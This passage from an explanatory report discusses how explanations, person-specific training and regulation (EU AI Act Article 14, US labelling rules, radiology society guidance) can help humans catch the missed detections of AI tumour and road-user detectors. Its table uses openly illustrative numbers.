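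The evidence on explanations that show a location is also mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which an AI's prediction raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not significant. By contrast, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a 2023 experiment in which physicians did better when the advice marked the area of the X-ray behind the prediction. Saliency maps and these marks only help with findings that the AI has reported.

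### Correcting what the user believes

The explanations above are the same for everyone, but users misunderstand a detector in different ways. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, argue that people assume an AI will decide as they would, and that they interpret an explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. Qi and colleagues' participants seemed to start from this assumption. If so, an explanation teaches people most where the detector's decisions differ from their own, and telling them what they already assume wastes their time.

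Hsiao and Chan (2023), in *Towards the next generation explainable AI that promotes AI-human mutual understanding*, propose building explanations around this. The software would estimate what the user believes about the AI, compare it with what the AI really does and then correct the difference. They present this as a framework for computer vision in general. Applied to misses, it could work as follows. This is a proposal that nobody appears to have built:

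1. The user looks at labelled images, with a box around every real road user, and says which ones the detector will find.
2. The software sorts the answers by situation, such as pedestrians in plain view or cyclists at dusk, and compares them with the detector's results on a large test set.
3. It picks the situation with the most misses that the user doesn't expect, and shows a few examples with a one-sentence description.
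4. The user makes predictions on new images, and the software repeats the process with whatever gap is now the largest.

The table shows how the choice in step 3 might work, with invented numbers for a driver who meets 100 road users.

| Situation | Road users | Driver expects the detector to find | Detector finds | Misses the driver doesn't expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in plain view | 45 | 99% | 98% | 0.5 |
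| Half-hidden car | 30 | 60% | 90% | 0 |
| Pedestrian in plain view | 20 | 98% | 88% | 2.0 |
| Cyclist at dusk | 5 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

The detector is weakest on cyclists at dusk, but this driver should learn about pedestrians first, because they account for the most misses the driver doesn't expect. A driver who already distrusted the detector around pedestrians would start with cyclists. This driver also underestimates how well the detector finds half-hidden cars, so learning that it usually finds them would free some attention for pedestrians.

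Step 1 is the main practical difficulty. Asking 20 questions about each of four situations takes 80 questions, and 20 answers give only a rough idea of whether someone expects the detector to find 90% or 98% of pedestrians. The software could also use a person's eye movements or braking, but a driver may look at a cyclist for many reasons other than doubting the detector. Each software update could also change which objects the detector misses, so drivers would have to unlearn some of their training.

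The method also works only if users can recognise the situations where misses are likely. If the detector finds one car and misses a nearly identical one, training can't teach them when to expect a miss. And the method assumes that people who know where misses are likely will look there, which may not be true of someone who has driven for hours without seeing one.

Mozannar and colleagues' experiment with lessons about a traffic light detector comes closest to testing whether lessons fitted to each person help them catch more of the detector's misses. But they fitted the lessons to typical users and didn't measure misses separately. A direct test would give half of the users lessons based on their own predictions and the other half lessons based on someone else's, then compare how many of the detector's misses each group caught.

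### What the law asks of overseers and developers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. As Vicente and Matute summarise it, developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their strengths and limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. The design must also help that person stay aware of the tendency to rely on AI too much.

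The article doesn't mention misses separately, and its wording fits false alarms more easily, because an overseer can interpret or override a box but a missed tumour has no box. The duty to explain the system's limits is therefore the most relevant part for misses. A developer could try to meet this duty by reporting a single sensitivity figure, but the experiments above suggest that this would do little to help a radiologist find the missed tumours. Vicente and Matute also note that current laws don't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need.

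As passed in 2024, the Act applies these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Either way, companies that sell tumour detectors don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle-approval laws, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly to driving detectors, but the Commission must take the same principles into account when it writes new rules for vehicles.

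US federal regulations require the labelling of software that both detects and diagnoses lesions on scans to describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor images or particular groups of patients. This is more useful to an overseer than a single miss rate, because a radiologist can recognise these situations. But the labelling is a document that comes with the product, and a radiologist may never open it while reading a scan.

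In a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand ask for more than the labelling. The statement recommends teaching radiologists the limits of a tool, testing the tool on the hospital's own kind of patients before using it, and then watching for drops in accuracy. It warns that automation bias may get worse when radiologists are tired or short-staffed. It also notes that results can depend on whether the software reads before, alongside or after the radiologist, so a hospital that changes the reading order can't assume the published results still apply.

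Watching for a rise in misses is especially important, because Alberdi and colleagues' questionnaires suggested that readers may not notice one themselves. A hospital that found such a rise could also reconsider when its radiologists see the detector's marks, because hiding them until after the first search withholds less help when the detector correctly marks fewer tumours.
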